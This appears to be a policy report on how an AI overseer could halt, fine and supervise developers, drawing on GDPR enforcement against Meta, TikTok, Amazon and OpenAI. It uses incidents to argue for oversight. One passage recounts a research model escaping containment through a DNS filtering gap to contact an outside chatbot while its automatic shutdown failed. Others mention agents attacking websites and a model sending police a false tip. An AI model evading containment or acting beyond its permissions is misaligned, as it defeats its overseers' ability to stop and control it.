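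The authorities have therefore shown that they can quickly stop practices that companies can do without. Their record is much weaker where a company would spend heavily to continue, although TikTok is only one such case. Informal requests may also look more successful than they are, because an authority has little reason to announce that a company ignored it. Companies sometimes retreat for other reasons, too. X restricted Grok's image tool after a global backlash over sexualised pictures of real people, before the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February. European authorities were not satisfied with the restrictions, according to the PBS article *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*.

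Another drawback of informal results, which the Cross-Border Data Forum stresses, is that they improve particular practices but set no precedent, so other companies do not learn what the rules are. Even the company involved apparently does not always learn, since X's 2024 undertaking did not stop it from training on other people's information two years later.

### Stopping a training run

An AI oversight body would have to stop some practices long before launch, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI voluntarily halted such work several times in 2026. In July it paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff using it saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

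After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Under a new procedure, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

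The procedure soon failed. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That was roughly two hours longer than the procedure allowed, unless staff had at first taken the alert for a false alarm.

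On 25 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. The public could still use ChatGPT, and companies could still build on OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run in question and planned a new one with more work on alignment. TechSpot reported that OpenAI said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing.

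No regulator could have intervened in time on 20 September. The Garante took two days to ban DeepSeek, which is very fast for a public authority but far too slow to stop a model that is already escaping. The developer therefore has to operate the emergency stop itself. An overseer could require an emergency stop, test it without warning and examine the records after each use. Such a test in early September might have revealed that OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work.

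An outside power would be more useful in deciding when work may resume. OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its confidence may have been justified, but OpenAI was judging the safety of a restart from which it would benefit. An overseer could keep the pause in force until the developer had demonstrated the fix, much as the DPC used Meta's pause to get answers about its training plans.

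An overseer of frontier AI developers would have to be much quicker than the DPC was with Meta. OpenAI's earlier pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, while Meta's pause lasted nearly a year. If reporting an incident could mean a year without training, developers would be tempted to describe their incidents as minor. A time limit like the one in Article 66 would help. For a halt to training, the limit could perhaps be a few weeks, after which the overseer would have to justify an extension.

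OpenAI's pause also had every advantage of the quick cases. The company agreed to it, could resume the work later and had not released the models. It is therefore little guide to what would happen if a developer refused. A developer that believed a competitor was about to overtake it might well refuse, possibly with its government's support. President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", although members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

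A developer that refused to halt would probably go to court with arguments like TikTok's. It could say that it would lose a lead over its rivals that nobody could value or restore, while the danger was only a possibility. That would usually be true of the danger, since the order would be meant to act before an accident. The developer would have a good chance of a stay under the approach Mulcahy took in November 2025, but a worse one under the Supreme Court's new test. That test is Irish law, so courts in other countries need not follow it.

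The statute that creates the overseer could keep short halts in force during an appeal unless the developer showed a strong case, and could require a court to hear the appeal within days. It could also promise compensation for a halt that turned out to be unlawful, which would answer the argument that a halt causes irreparable loss. The compensation might run to billions, though, and an overseer that feared this might hesitate to act. Judges would also need to see the evidence quickly, and some of it would be secret.

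The wording of an order would also matter. An order to stop training a model would not by itself prevent staff from using the latest saved version, which is why OpenAI's pause extended to evaluations and the use of tools. X's 2024 undertaking may not have covered later posts. An overseer would have to specify which versions of a model the developer must stop running, and whether it could continue the safety tests needed to show that it had fixed the problem.

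## Fines and what happens to them in court

Unlike a corrective order, which changes what a company does next, a fine punishes past conduct, and it affects later conduct only if companies expect to pay. The GDPR allows fines large enough to worry even the richest companies, but Irish courts have not yet confirmed any of the DPC's largest fines.

### How the GDPR sets the amount

Article 83 of the GDPR requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and sets two ceilings. The lower is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ISW Legal's *Article 83* lists record-keeping, security and breach notification among the duties the lower ceiling covers. That ceiling also covers impact assessments, so it would apply to any fine in the DPC's inquiry into Google's PaLM 2.

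The higher ceiling is €20 million or 4% of turnover, again whichever is higher. It applies to violations of the GDPR's basic principles, people's rights over their data, and the rules on transfers out of the EU. According to Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*, it also applies to companies that disobey an authority's order or fail to comply with its investigation. It makes sense to include obstruction here, because if the penalty for it were small, a company with something serious to hide could reduce its fine by refusing to cooperate.

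The GDPR takes its definition of a company from competition law, so the maximum fine normally depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, and a multinational cannot lower it by putting a small subsidiary in charge of Europe. Basing the maximum on a percentage of turnover suits companies with large sales but works badly for some AI developers. A laboratory with billions in investment and almost no sales would face a maximum fine of €20 million, which may be less than it spends on one training run.

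Below the ceiling, the authority has to consider a list of factors, including:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and how many people it affected
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently
- what the company did to limit the damage, and how well it cooperated
- whether the authority learned of the breach from the company itself
- any earlier breaches
- what the company gained financially

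Fines tend to be well below the legal maximum. The largest so far, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the group's turnover the previous year.

### What Ireland has imposed and collected

The DPC publishes a ledger of its fines with the status of each. On 20 April 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* listed 35 entries worth just under €4.04 billion. They break down as follows:

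| Status | Entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million |
| Awaiting confirmation by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |

The DPC had therefore collected about 0.5% of the total. One fine, imposed on Meta in March 2022, accounts for €17 million of the €20 million collected. Most of the others that paid were organisations such as banks, councils and health bodies, although Twitter paid €450,000. Eleven of the 12 fines under appeal were imposed on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. By September 2026, after a new fine on Google, the total had risen to about €4.5 billion and the DPC had still collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

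The gap results mostly from Irish procedure. No fine is payable until a court confirms it, even if the company accepts it. When a company doesn't appeal, the DPC asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, then sends a notice giving the company 28 days to pay. This can be slow. Meta did not contest its €17 million fine, but the court didn't confirm it until about the end of November, more than eight months after the decision. The Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines* reported that it was one of six approved together. When the DPC last updated the ledger, a €29,500 fine on Sligo County Council had been pending since November 2024.

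An appeal automatically suspends collection of a fine. TikTok had to persuade a judge to suspend the order about its data transfers, but it could put off paying the €530 million fine just by appealing. A company with a large fine therefore has a reason to appeal even if it expects to lose, because it keeps the money in the meantime. The dating app Tinder appealed within about five weeks of a decision in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

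Fines that are paid go to the Irish government's central fund. This arrangement is worth copying, because a regulator that kept its fines would have a financial motive to impose them.

Critics of the DPC sometimes confuse unpaid fines with overturned ones. In December 2024, the DPC told The Journal (2024) that it had not written off any of its fines and did not consider any of them uncollectable. The April ledger lists no fine as annulled or reduced. But this is weaker evidence for the DPC than it sounds, because hardly any of the large fines had reached the stage where a court could annul them.

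### How the appeals have gone so far

WhatsApp's €225 million fine of August 2021 is the oldest of those under appeal. The DPC opened its investigation in December 2018 and sent a draft decision to the other authorities two years later. They disagreed with parts of it, so the EDPB settled the dispute and required the DPC to change the fine. WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's decision before the EU's General Court, which ruled in December 2022 that the company could sue only in Ireland.

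In February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling and sent the case back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021*, 2026). By then the EU courts had spent more than four years on whether WhatsApp could bring its case, and had not yet considered whether it had broken the law.

One slow case can delay others. Meta's appeal over its €1.2 billion fine could not proceed until the EU court had ruled on WhatsApp, according to Newman's *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (2026). Meta also asked the Irish High Court to adjourn its challenge to fines of €265 million until that ruling, but the Court of Appeal decided that the challenge had to go ahead (The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, 2025).

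LinkedIn's case began with a complaint in 2018 on behalf of 8,540 users. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined the company €310 million six years later, in October 2024. LinkedIn appealed, and the High Court first had to decide what kind of appeal Irish law allows. Ms Justice Nessa Cahill held in 2026 that a company must use one procedure to contest the fine and another to contest the finding of breach, according to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*. That October the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on these preliminary issues, so two years after the fine the main argument had not begun.

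Ireland's High Court upheld the finding of breach behind TikTok's €530 million fine and, on 29 July 2026, referred four questions about Article 83 of the GDPR to the Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. The High Court is unlikely to settle how much TikTok owes until it has the answers.

Some companies go to court before they are fined. Meta challenged a draft decision that proposed fines of up to €430 million and lost in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). The inquiry goes back to a complaint from 2018.

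Ireland is not unusually slow for such litigation. Britain's privacy regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, and in August 2026 a tribunal was still ruling on a preliminary issue, according to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026). The European Commission fined Google in a competition case over its Android system in 2018, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine, at €4.1 billion, only in 2026 (Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). Very large fines can survive in court, but a regulator should expect to wait most of a decade.

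### Amazon's fine in Luxembourg

In May 2018, days after the GDPR began to apply, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about how Amazon used people's data to choose which advertisements to show them. Luxembourg's CNPD, Amazon's lead authority, opened an investigation in April 2019. In July 2021 it ordered Amazon to change its practices and fined the company €746 million, then a record, with a further penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay in complying.

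Amazon appealed, and a judge suspended the order that December. A lower court upheld the whole decision in March 2025, but Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026 and sent the case back to the CNPD.

The Administrative Court agreed that Amazon had broken the law. According to PPC Land (2026), the fullest account of the judgment, the court confirmed that Amazon had no valid legal ground for this use of data, told people too little about it, and did not properly respect their rights to see, correct and delete the data it held. Amazon had relied on its "legitimate interest" in advertising, a legal ground that applies only when the use of data is necessary. By the time of the final hearing, Amazon was asking people for consent instead, and it did not argue that consent served its business any worse. The court took this as a sign that the old practice had never been necessary.

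The judges overturned the fine because the CNPD had not established that Amazon was at fault or considered whether a milder measure would be enough. The CNPD had accepted that the breaches were unintentional and that Amazon had acted in good faith, but it used this only to reduce the amount. In court it described fines as "the rule" when a company breaks the GDPR. The judges replied, in effect, that an authority with several measures available must consider which one to use. They also struck out a finding about the right to object to data use, because the CNPD had first raised it as a separate charge in the final decision and Amazon had had no chance to answer.

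Amazon and the CNPD both welcomed parts of the ruling. *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (Foo, 2026) reported that an Amazon spokesperson called the original fine "disproportionate". The CNPD (2026) said that the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety" and that the CNPD's action had brought Amazon into full compliance.

The CNPD's claim has some force. Amazon changed its practices while the order was suspended and without having paid anything. However, it may have had other reasons. Since 2024, the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, has restricted several uses of data for advertising without consent. The CNPD can still impose a new fine, but it would have to show that Amazon was negligent by the legal standards of 2019 and the following years, and justify fining conduct that has already stopped.

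### Why an authority has to prove fault

In two rulings on 5 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company only for a breach that was intentional or negligent. The fine was overturned because of this requirement. One ruling concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, and the other Lithuania's national public health centre. Article 83 lists intention and negligence among its factors, and the CNPD had read them as affecting only the size of a fine.

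Negligence is fairly easy to establish. Under the test PPC Land quotes, a company is negligent if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised this. The authority does not have to identify a particular manager who knew about the breach. But it does have to carry out the analysis, and the CNPD conceded that it never had.

The CNPD made its decision more than two years before the rulings, but they still applied to it, because the Court of Justice's interpretation of a law is supposed to hold from the date the law came into force. This seems hard on a regulator that could not have known about the missing step, but it is fair to Amazon, which should not have to pay €746 million just because its case came early. The first large fines under a new law are likely to run into requirements nobody has yet spelled out, and a new AI oversight body would face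 this problem for years.

If fines required proof of fault, a frontier AI developer whose own risk limits under the AI Act's Code of Practice proved too loose could argue that it could not have known they were unlawful. An overseer could largely close off this defence by first warning the developer in writing, since a company that ignores a specific warning can hardly claim to have been unaware. A warning takes little effort and would make a later fine much easier to defend in court.

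The other problem is conduct that no person chose. Nobody at Anthropic told Claude to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, so an overseer could not call the tip itself intentional. It would have to ask whether Anthropic was negligent in letting a model act on random live web pages without forbidding it to submit forms. Courts answer similar questions about dangerous machinery, but answering this one requires evidence of what careful developers do, and an industry this young has few settled practices to compare.

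### What a fine is worth as a deterrent

A company that considers breaking a rule will discount the fine in several ways. The authority may never find the breach, a court may annul the fine, and payment may be years away. The expected cost can be written as:

expected cost = F × p × s ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here F is the fine, p the chance that the authority finds a breach and imposes the fine, s the chance that the fine survives appeal, t the years until payment, and r the annual return the company can earn on the money in the meantime.

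The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so a 4% ceiling allows a fine of up to €800 million. By skipping a safety test that the law requires, it can release a model three months early and earn an extra €300 million. It can earn 10% a year on money it has not yet paid.

| Invented scenario | Fine | Chance of a finding | Chance of surviving appeal | Years until payment | Expected cost |
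|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €800m | 50% | 60% | 6 | €135m |
| Fine at a quarter of the ceiling | €200m | 50% | 60% | 6 | €34m |
| Faster payment | €800m | 50% | 60% | 2 | €198m |
| Better audits | €800m | 90% | 60% | 6 | €244m |
| Better audits, sounder decisions and faster payment | €800m | 90% | 90% | 2 | €536m |

Under the starting assumptions, the developer expects to lose €135 million and gain €300 million by skipping the test, so on these numbers alone it skips it. To change that by raising the maximum fine alone, legislators would have to set it at about €1.77 billion, or nearly 9% of turnover. Better audits, faster payment and sounder decisions would together be more than enough, but neither better audits nor faster payment would be enough alone. The chance of finding a breach is multiplied by the chance of winning in court, so a high maximum fine does little to deter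 developers if the authority rarely finds breaches or often loses in court.

The calculation omits several factors, most of which make breaking the rule less attractive. A developer found in breach may lose customers and staff, and people who were harmed may sue. A corrective order can also cost far more than a fine. TikTok estimated that the transfer order would cost it several times the €530 million fine. An authority may also consider the financial gain when it sets a fine, and treat a second breach more severely.

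Other factors missing from the example make fines a weaker deterrent. Executives who expect to leave within six years may care little about a fine that their successors will pay. In a race to release the best model, three months may be worth much more than the immediate profit. Nobody has good figures for p or s in frontier AI, so the example is useful for comparing reforms but can't predict what a real company would do.

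### Fines for harm that cannot be undone

Most breaches of data law are at least partly reversible. A company can delete data or rewrite a notice, and a fine some years later still gives it a reason to do better. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, no later payment would repair the damage. The threat of a fine would also be too weak a deterrent, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A developer worth €50 billion could lose at most €50 billion, even if an accident cost the public fifty times that.

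This is a strong argument against relying on fines for the harm itself, but a much weaker one against fines for failing to take steps meant to prevent it. The GDPR already allows an authority to punish a company for a missing impact assessment or a late report even if nobody was harmed. An AI law could do the same for a developer that skips a capability test, lets its emergency stop fail or refuses an auditor access. Those breaches happen before any disaster, and an overseer can often prove them from records. Fine ceilings differ widely across existing AI laws, but which duties they apply to probably matters more.

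Daily penalties like those the CNPD threatened Amazon with would suit some of these duties better than a single large fine. A developer that withholds records would owe a little more each day until it handed them over, so it would pay little if it cooperated quickly. If a release could be catastrophic, however, the overseer needs the power to order the developer to stop it, and a fine helps mainly by making the developer take that order seriously.

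### Whether to copy strict court review

Companies object in principle to regulators imposing penalties this large. BreakingNews.ie reported in *TikTok given permission to challenge €530m fine over transfer of personal data* that TikTok calls its fine "penal". Meta has argued that Ireland's constitution allows only courts to impose such sums. The companies have an interest in making this objection, but it is serious because a fine of several hundred million euros can exceed anything a criminal court would impose for a similar offence, and the DPC both investigates and decides the case.

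Judicial review is especially important because the authorities are independent. When Germany objected that nobody could hold such an authority accountable, the Court of Justice cited review by the courts as one of the remedies. Judges have also found real mistakes. The CNPD never considered whether something less than its €746 million fine on Amazon would be enough, and the DPC refused to consider an expert opinion submitted by TikTok. The court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine in the same month that Amazon won. An AI oversight body that could make such mistakes without correction would endanger developers and, before long, its own reputation.

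Court review on this scale plausibly favours companies that can pay for years of litigation and discourages regulators from taking difficult cases. These effects would come largely from delay and from who holds the fine during an appeal, and addressing those causes would not require judges to review cases less closely.

Legislators could change who holds the money during an appeal. A company that challenges one of the European Commission's competition fines must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If an AI law did the same, and added interest for whichever side won, a company could no longer use an appeal to delay payment cheaply. In the invented example, this would raise the expected cost from €135 million to €240 million without limiting the company's right to a full hearing. A developer with little cash might struggle to get a guarantee, so a judge would need the power to make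 exceptions.

Legislators could also let courts decide a case themselves instead of sending it back to the regulator. The Luxembourg judges thought they could not decide whether Amazon had been negligent, because Amazon would then lose its right to have a first decision on that question reviewed. They sent the case back to the CNPD nearly seven years after the investigation began. In December 2025, France's Council of State did the analysis itself in a case about a separate Amazon fine, and cut the fine from €32 million to €15 million. In LinkedIn's case, Cahill read Irish law as giving the High Court a "wholly untrammelled" power to substitute its own decision on a fine, though the Supreme Court may disagree.

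Judges are well placed to decide whether a fine is too high, but less so to decide whether a developer's test for bioweapons risk was good enough. A court that replaced the overseer's view of the test with its own could easily make the law worse. Cahill argued that a judge should consider, issue by issue, whether the regulator's technical expertise deserves deference. For AI, this would make the overseer's written reasons very important, because a judge can defer to an expert's conclusion only if the expert has explained it.

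## Which country's authority is in charge

The Court of Rome overturned OpenAI's €15 million fine after deciding that Italy was the wrong country to impose it, so the judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Disputes like this arise because a product such as ChatGPT reaches people in every EU country, and each country has an authority that could investigate. The GDPR addresses this with the one-stop-shop, which gives a company's cross-border cases to its lead authority.

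### How the one-stop-shop works

A use of data is "cross-border" if it involves a company's establishments in more than one EU country, or if it involves only one establishment but substantially affects people in several countries. Articles 56, 60 and 65 of the GDPR then set out these steps:

1. The authorities identify the company's main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how it uses the data.
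2. The authority in that country becomes the lead authority, and the company deals with it alone.
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the company's conduct substantially affects people.
4. The other authorities have four weeks to object, with reasons. If none does, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others have two more weeks.
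5. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. It normally needs a two-thirds majority and has one month, or two in a complex case.
6. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's.

Legislators wanted to spare companies contradictory orders from different countries and to give people the same protection wherever they live. People can still complain to their own country's authority, which passes the case to the one in charge. This creates a lot of work between authorities. In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints and received 1,015 formal requests for assistance from other European regulators.

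Other authorities can still handle a case that substantially affects people only in their country, take urgent measures under Article 66, or act if the lead authority declines a case. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any authority can investigate it.

### How the other authorities raised WhatsApp's fine

The objection procedure led to a higher fine for WhatsApp, €225 million. Several authorities, including France's and Italy's, thought the DPC's draft decision was too lenient. On 28 July 2021 the EDPB required the DPC to find additional breaches and impose substantially higher fines, according to PPC Land's *Europe’s top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*.

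In a later case, Meta argued that it did not need people's consent to show them personalised advertising, because the advertising was necessary to perform its contract with them. The DPC's draft accepted this. Other authorities objected that such a reading would reduce the GDPR to a "pro forma instrument" (Zhou 2025, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*). The EDPB overruled the DPC's reading of the law, and the DPC then fined Meta €390 million. The EDPB's correction probably mattered more here than in the WhatsApp case, because other social networks could have copied Meta's argument if it had succeeded.

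The procedure works less well when the lead authority has not investigated an issue. The other authorities see a draft only after the lead authority has gathered its evidence, and they can't easily gather more themselves. The EDPB can tell the lead authority to investigate further, but this may lead to another lawsuit. In January 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the DPC's objections to investigating a complaint about Meta's handling of sensitive data, as PPC Land reported. The complaint was made on the day the GDPR began to apply, nearly seven years earlier.

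Open disputes have become rare. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, and the other authorities agreed to the DPC's decision on TikTok's transfers to China. The DPC may have learned what the others will accept, or they may have become less willing to challenge its decisions, but the number of disputes alone can't show which.

WhatsApp's challenge to the EDPB's decision is now back before the General Court, which must rule on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union let the challenge proceed in February 2026 because the EDPB's decision bound the DPC and left it no discretion over the result. WhatsApp welcomed the chance to hold what it called an "unelected authority" to account, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026).

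That demand is fair because the EDPB largely determined the outcome. But a company can now challenge the same fine in two court systems, contesting the EDPB's decision in the EU courts and the lead authority's decision in the national courts. A law that gave AI regulators a similar way to settle disputes could avoid this by sending both challenges to the same court.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine

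OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined OpenAI, traces the case to press reports of a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. After its temporary ban that spring, the Garante kept investigating, and on 26 January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR.

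Less than three weeks later, on 15 February, the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment and so became its lead authority. The Garante nevertheless continued. On 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it
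- not identified a legal ground for using personal data before it trained its models
- told people too little about how it used their data
- had no system for checking users' ages
- not run an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground, jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine.

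The argument depended on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which concerns companies whose main establishment changes during a case. The Board wrote that if a company creates an EU establishment before the final decision in a case, the case moves to the new lead authority. OpenAI argued that the Garante should therefore have sent the case to Ireland in February 2024, as other authorities had done with theirs.

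The Garante replied that it had punished only breaches that ended by 15 February 2024, while there was still no lead authority. It thought the law in force at the time of a breach should determine who could punish it. It also pointed out that the EDPB had described the questions in the Opinion as mainly about continuing or repeated breaches. The Garante had sent Ireland its files on the conduct it considered ongoing.

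Colla rejected this for several reasons. "Mainly" does not mean "only", and the EDPB had used the word because a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. OpenAI's place of establishment had changed during the case, but the law had not. If jurisdiction depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew who was entitled to judge it, and one case could be split between two authorities.

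This has the advantage of giving everyone a date they can check, but it also gives the company some control over that date. OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, four days after the bug, and the court made no finding about the company's motives. A company with millions of European users has ordinary reasons to open an office there, but another company could do the same to escape a fine.

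### Who can now judge ChatGPT's launch

The ruling may have left nobody able to punish the violations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, note that the court took the case from the Garante without showing that the DPC could judge conduct from before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The clearest example is the data breach, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it would have passed around 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI Ireland was created.

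Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and which about a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek opened a recognised EU office a month before one of them issued a fine, all of them would lose jurisdiction over their cases. They suggest that the Court of Justice may need to decide whether the new lead authority could take over.

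*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), from the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, is less pessimistic and presumes that the DPC will now deal with the alleged breaches. The EDPB's Opinion supports this view. The Board wrote that a transferred case continues under the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not consider what had happened before the transfer. It also said that its cut-off would reduce the risk of no authority taking charge. So the gap is a serious possibility, but no court has confirmed that it exists.

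In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, according to PPC Land. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

The DPC has not publicly explained what it has done with the files it received. None of the new inquiries it announced in 2025 concerned OpenAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted after the ruling that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. According to its article, an official from one of them announced shortly after the Italian fine that a decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear "imminently". If this account is right, at least one authority besides the Garante thought it could still act.

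The Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the fine was proportionate but found the Garante's conclusions about the breaches hard to dispute. Canadian regulators similarly found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, no decision on the question is in force in the EU.

To prevent a repeat, legislators could fix jurisdiction on the day an authority formally opens a case, so that the officials who gathered the evidence finish it. Or they could let the case move but state that the new lead authority can punish earlier conduct. For AI, the second option seems better, because a developer could otherwise face a dozen separate decisions about one model. But it would need a deadline, after which the original authority could take the case back.

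### Whether companies choose their regulator

OpenAI wanted Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) as its single overseer, as Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had before it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. Critics say the one-stop-shop lets large companies choose a lenient regulator. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* mentions the DPC's reputation for leniency and Ireland's favourable taxes as reasons for moving there.

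Tax is probably the better explanation for the older companies, since Google and Facebook chose Dublin years before the one-stop-shop existed. A company also needs a real establishment to qualify, which makes the choice harder to manipulate than if a mailing address were enough. Still, a developer deciding between Dublin and Berlin today knows which regulator it would get in each.

The DPC's draft decisions on WhatsApp and Meta were softer than the other authorities wanted, but it has also imposed most of the largest GDPR fines. Concentrating oversight in one authority would be a problem even if the DPC were strict. One office's backlog or legal mistake affects people across the EU. So does one country's court procedure, as the long suspension of the TikTok order showed. But a lead authority for several companies can deal with a new practice at all of them at once, which is how the DPC obtained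 its recent commitments on private messages.

When a company has a lead authority, another authority can normally act against it alone only in a local case or, briefly, in an emergency. Defenders of the network argue that authorities elsewhere can step in when the lead authority does not. They usually cite the Garante's quick bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek had a lead authority at the time.

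Local authorities are therefore strongest against newcomers and weaker against companies already set up in the EU, which have most of the users. The Rome ruling weakens them further, because a newcomer can now end their cases by setting up in the EU. It does not affect their emergency powers under Article 66, which Colla listed among the exceptions to the one-stop-shop. For dangerous AI models, a power to act within days would be more useful than a power to fine years later, though it would protect people in only one country.

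### A few developers, mostly outside Europe

The one-stop-shop suits a market with many thousands of companies spread over many countries, where each authority leads on some cases and comments on others. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If they all put their EU headquarters in Dublin, the Irish regulator would in practice lead on every case involving them, and the other 26 national regulators would comment.

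The main establishment is also a poor guide to who should oversee a model. An EU subsidiary can decide how a service handles Europeans' data, so its office is a sensible place to investigate. But the decisions about how to train and test a frontier model may all be made in California. The computers and engineers may be in the United States too, and the EU office may have mostly sales staff and lawyers.

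It is also unclear which countries a dangerous model "affects". The Garante could limit its ChatGPT ban to people in Italy because it was protecting their data. If a model helped someone in Portugal attack a hospital network in Sweden, a Swedish ban on the model would not protect the hospital. Each country therefore has an interest in how every other country controls access, and developers usually release a model in many countries at once.

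American critics object to the burden of European rules on US companies. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that the AI Act binds any provider whose models reach people in the EU, and that the leading suppliers are American. She argues that the costs could deter investment and help China catch up. A single overseer would answer only part of this objection, because developers would no longer have to explain the same test to 27 offices but would still have to meet European standards.

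### A national body, a network or a central body

The EU put the European Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose models, so no lead national authority has to be chosen for them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which it could do without first working out which country was in charge. Zhou expects this arrangement to improve enforcement, while the parts of the Act that national bodies enforce may repeat the GDPR's inconsistencies.

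The main alternatives compare as follows:

| | One national body | Network of national bodies | One central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its decisions apply | One country | Every member country | Every member country |
| Who decides | The body itself | The lead authority, or a joint board if others object | The body itself |
| If it is too slow or lenient | Other countries can act separately | Other authorities can object or take short emergency measures | Nobody can step in unless the law provides for it |
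| If the developer's home state objects | One government faces the pressure | The lead authority's government faces most of it, but the others can outvote the authority | The home state has to confront the whole bloc, but needs a concession from only one body |

The last row matters because the United States already objects to how the EU enforces its technology laws. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks. On 24 September 2026 the US government asked to join X's court case on the company's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that making such laws was the EU's "sovereign right" and that it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against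 X*, 2026).

Asking to join a court case is a fairly orderly way to object, since judges decide the merits of the argument. Other kinds of pressure are harder to resist. The US State Department has pushed to restrict immigration by people it considers complicit in "censorship" of Americans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Locks Arms With Musk’s X Against EU Tech Enforcement*. The US ambassador to the EU said that if the EU's rules were meant to favour European competitors, the US would need to respond.

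A single national body would be the most exposed to pressure from abroad. Complete independence would protect an Irish regulator from its own minister's instructions, but not from a US travel ban on its officials. Ireland also depends heavily on American companies, and a developer might decide that it could do without one small market.

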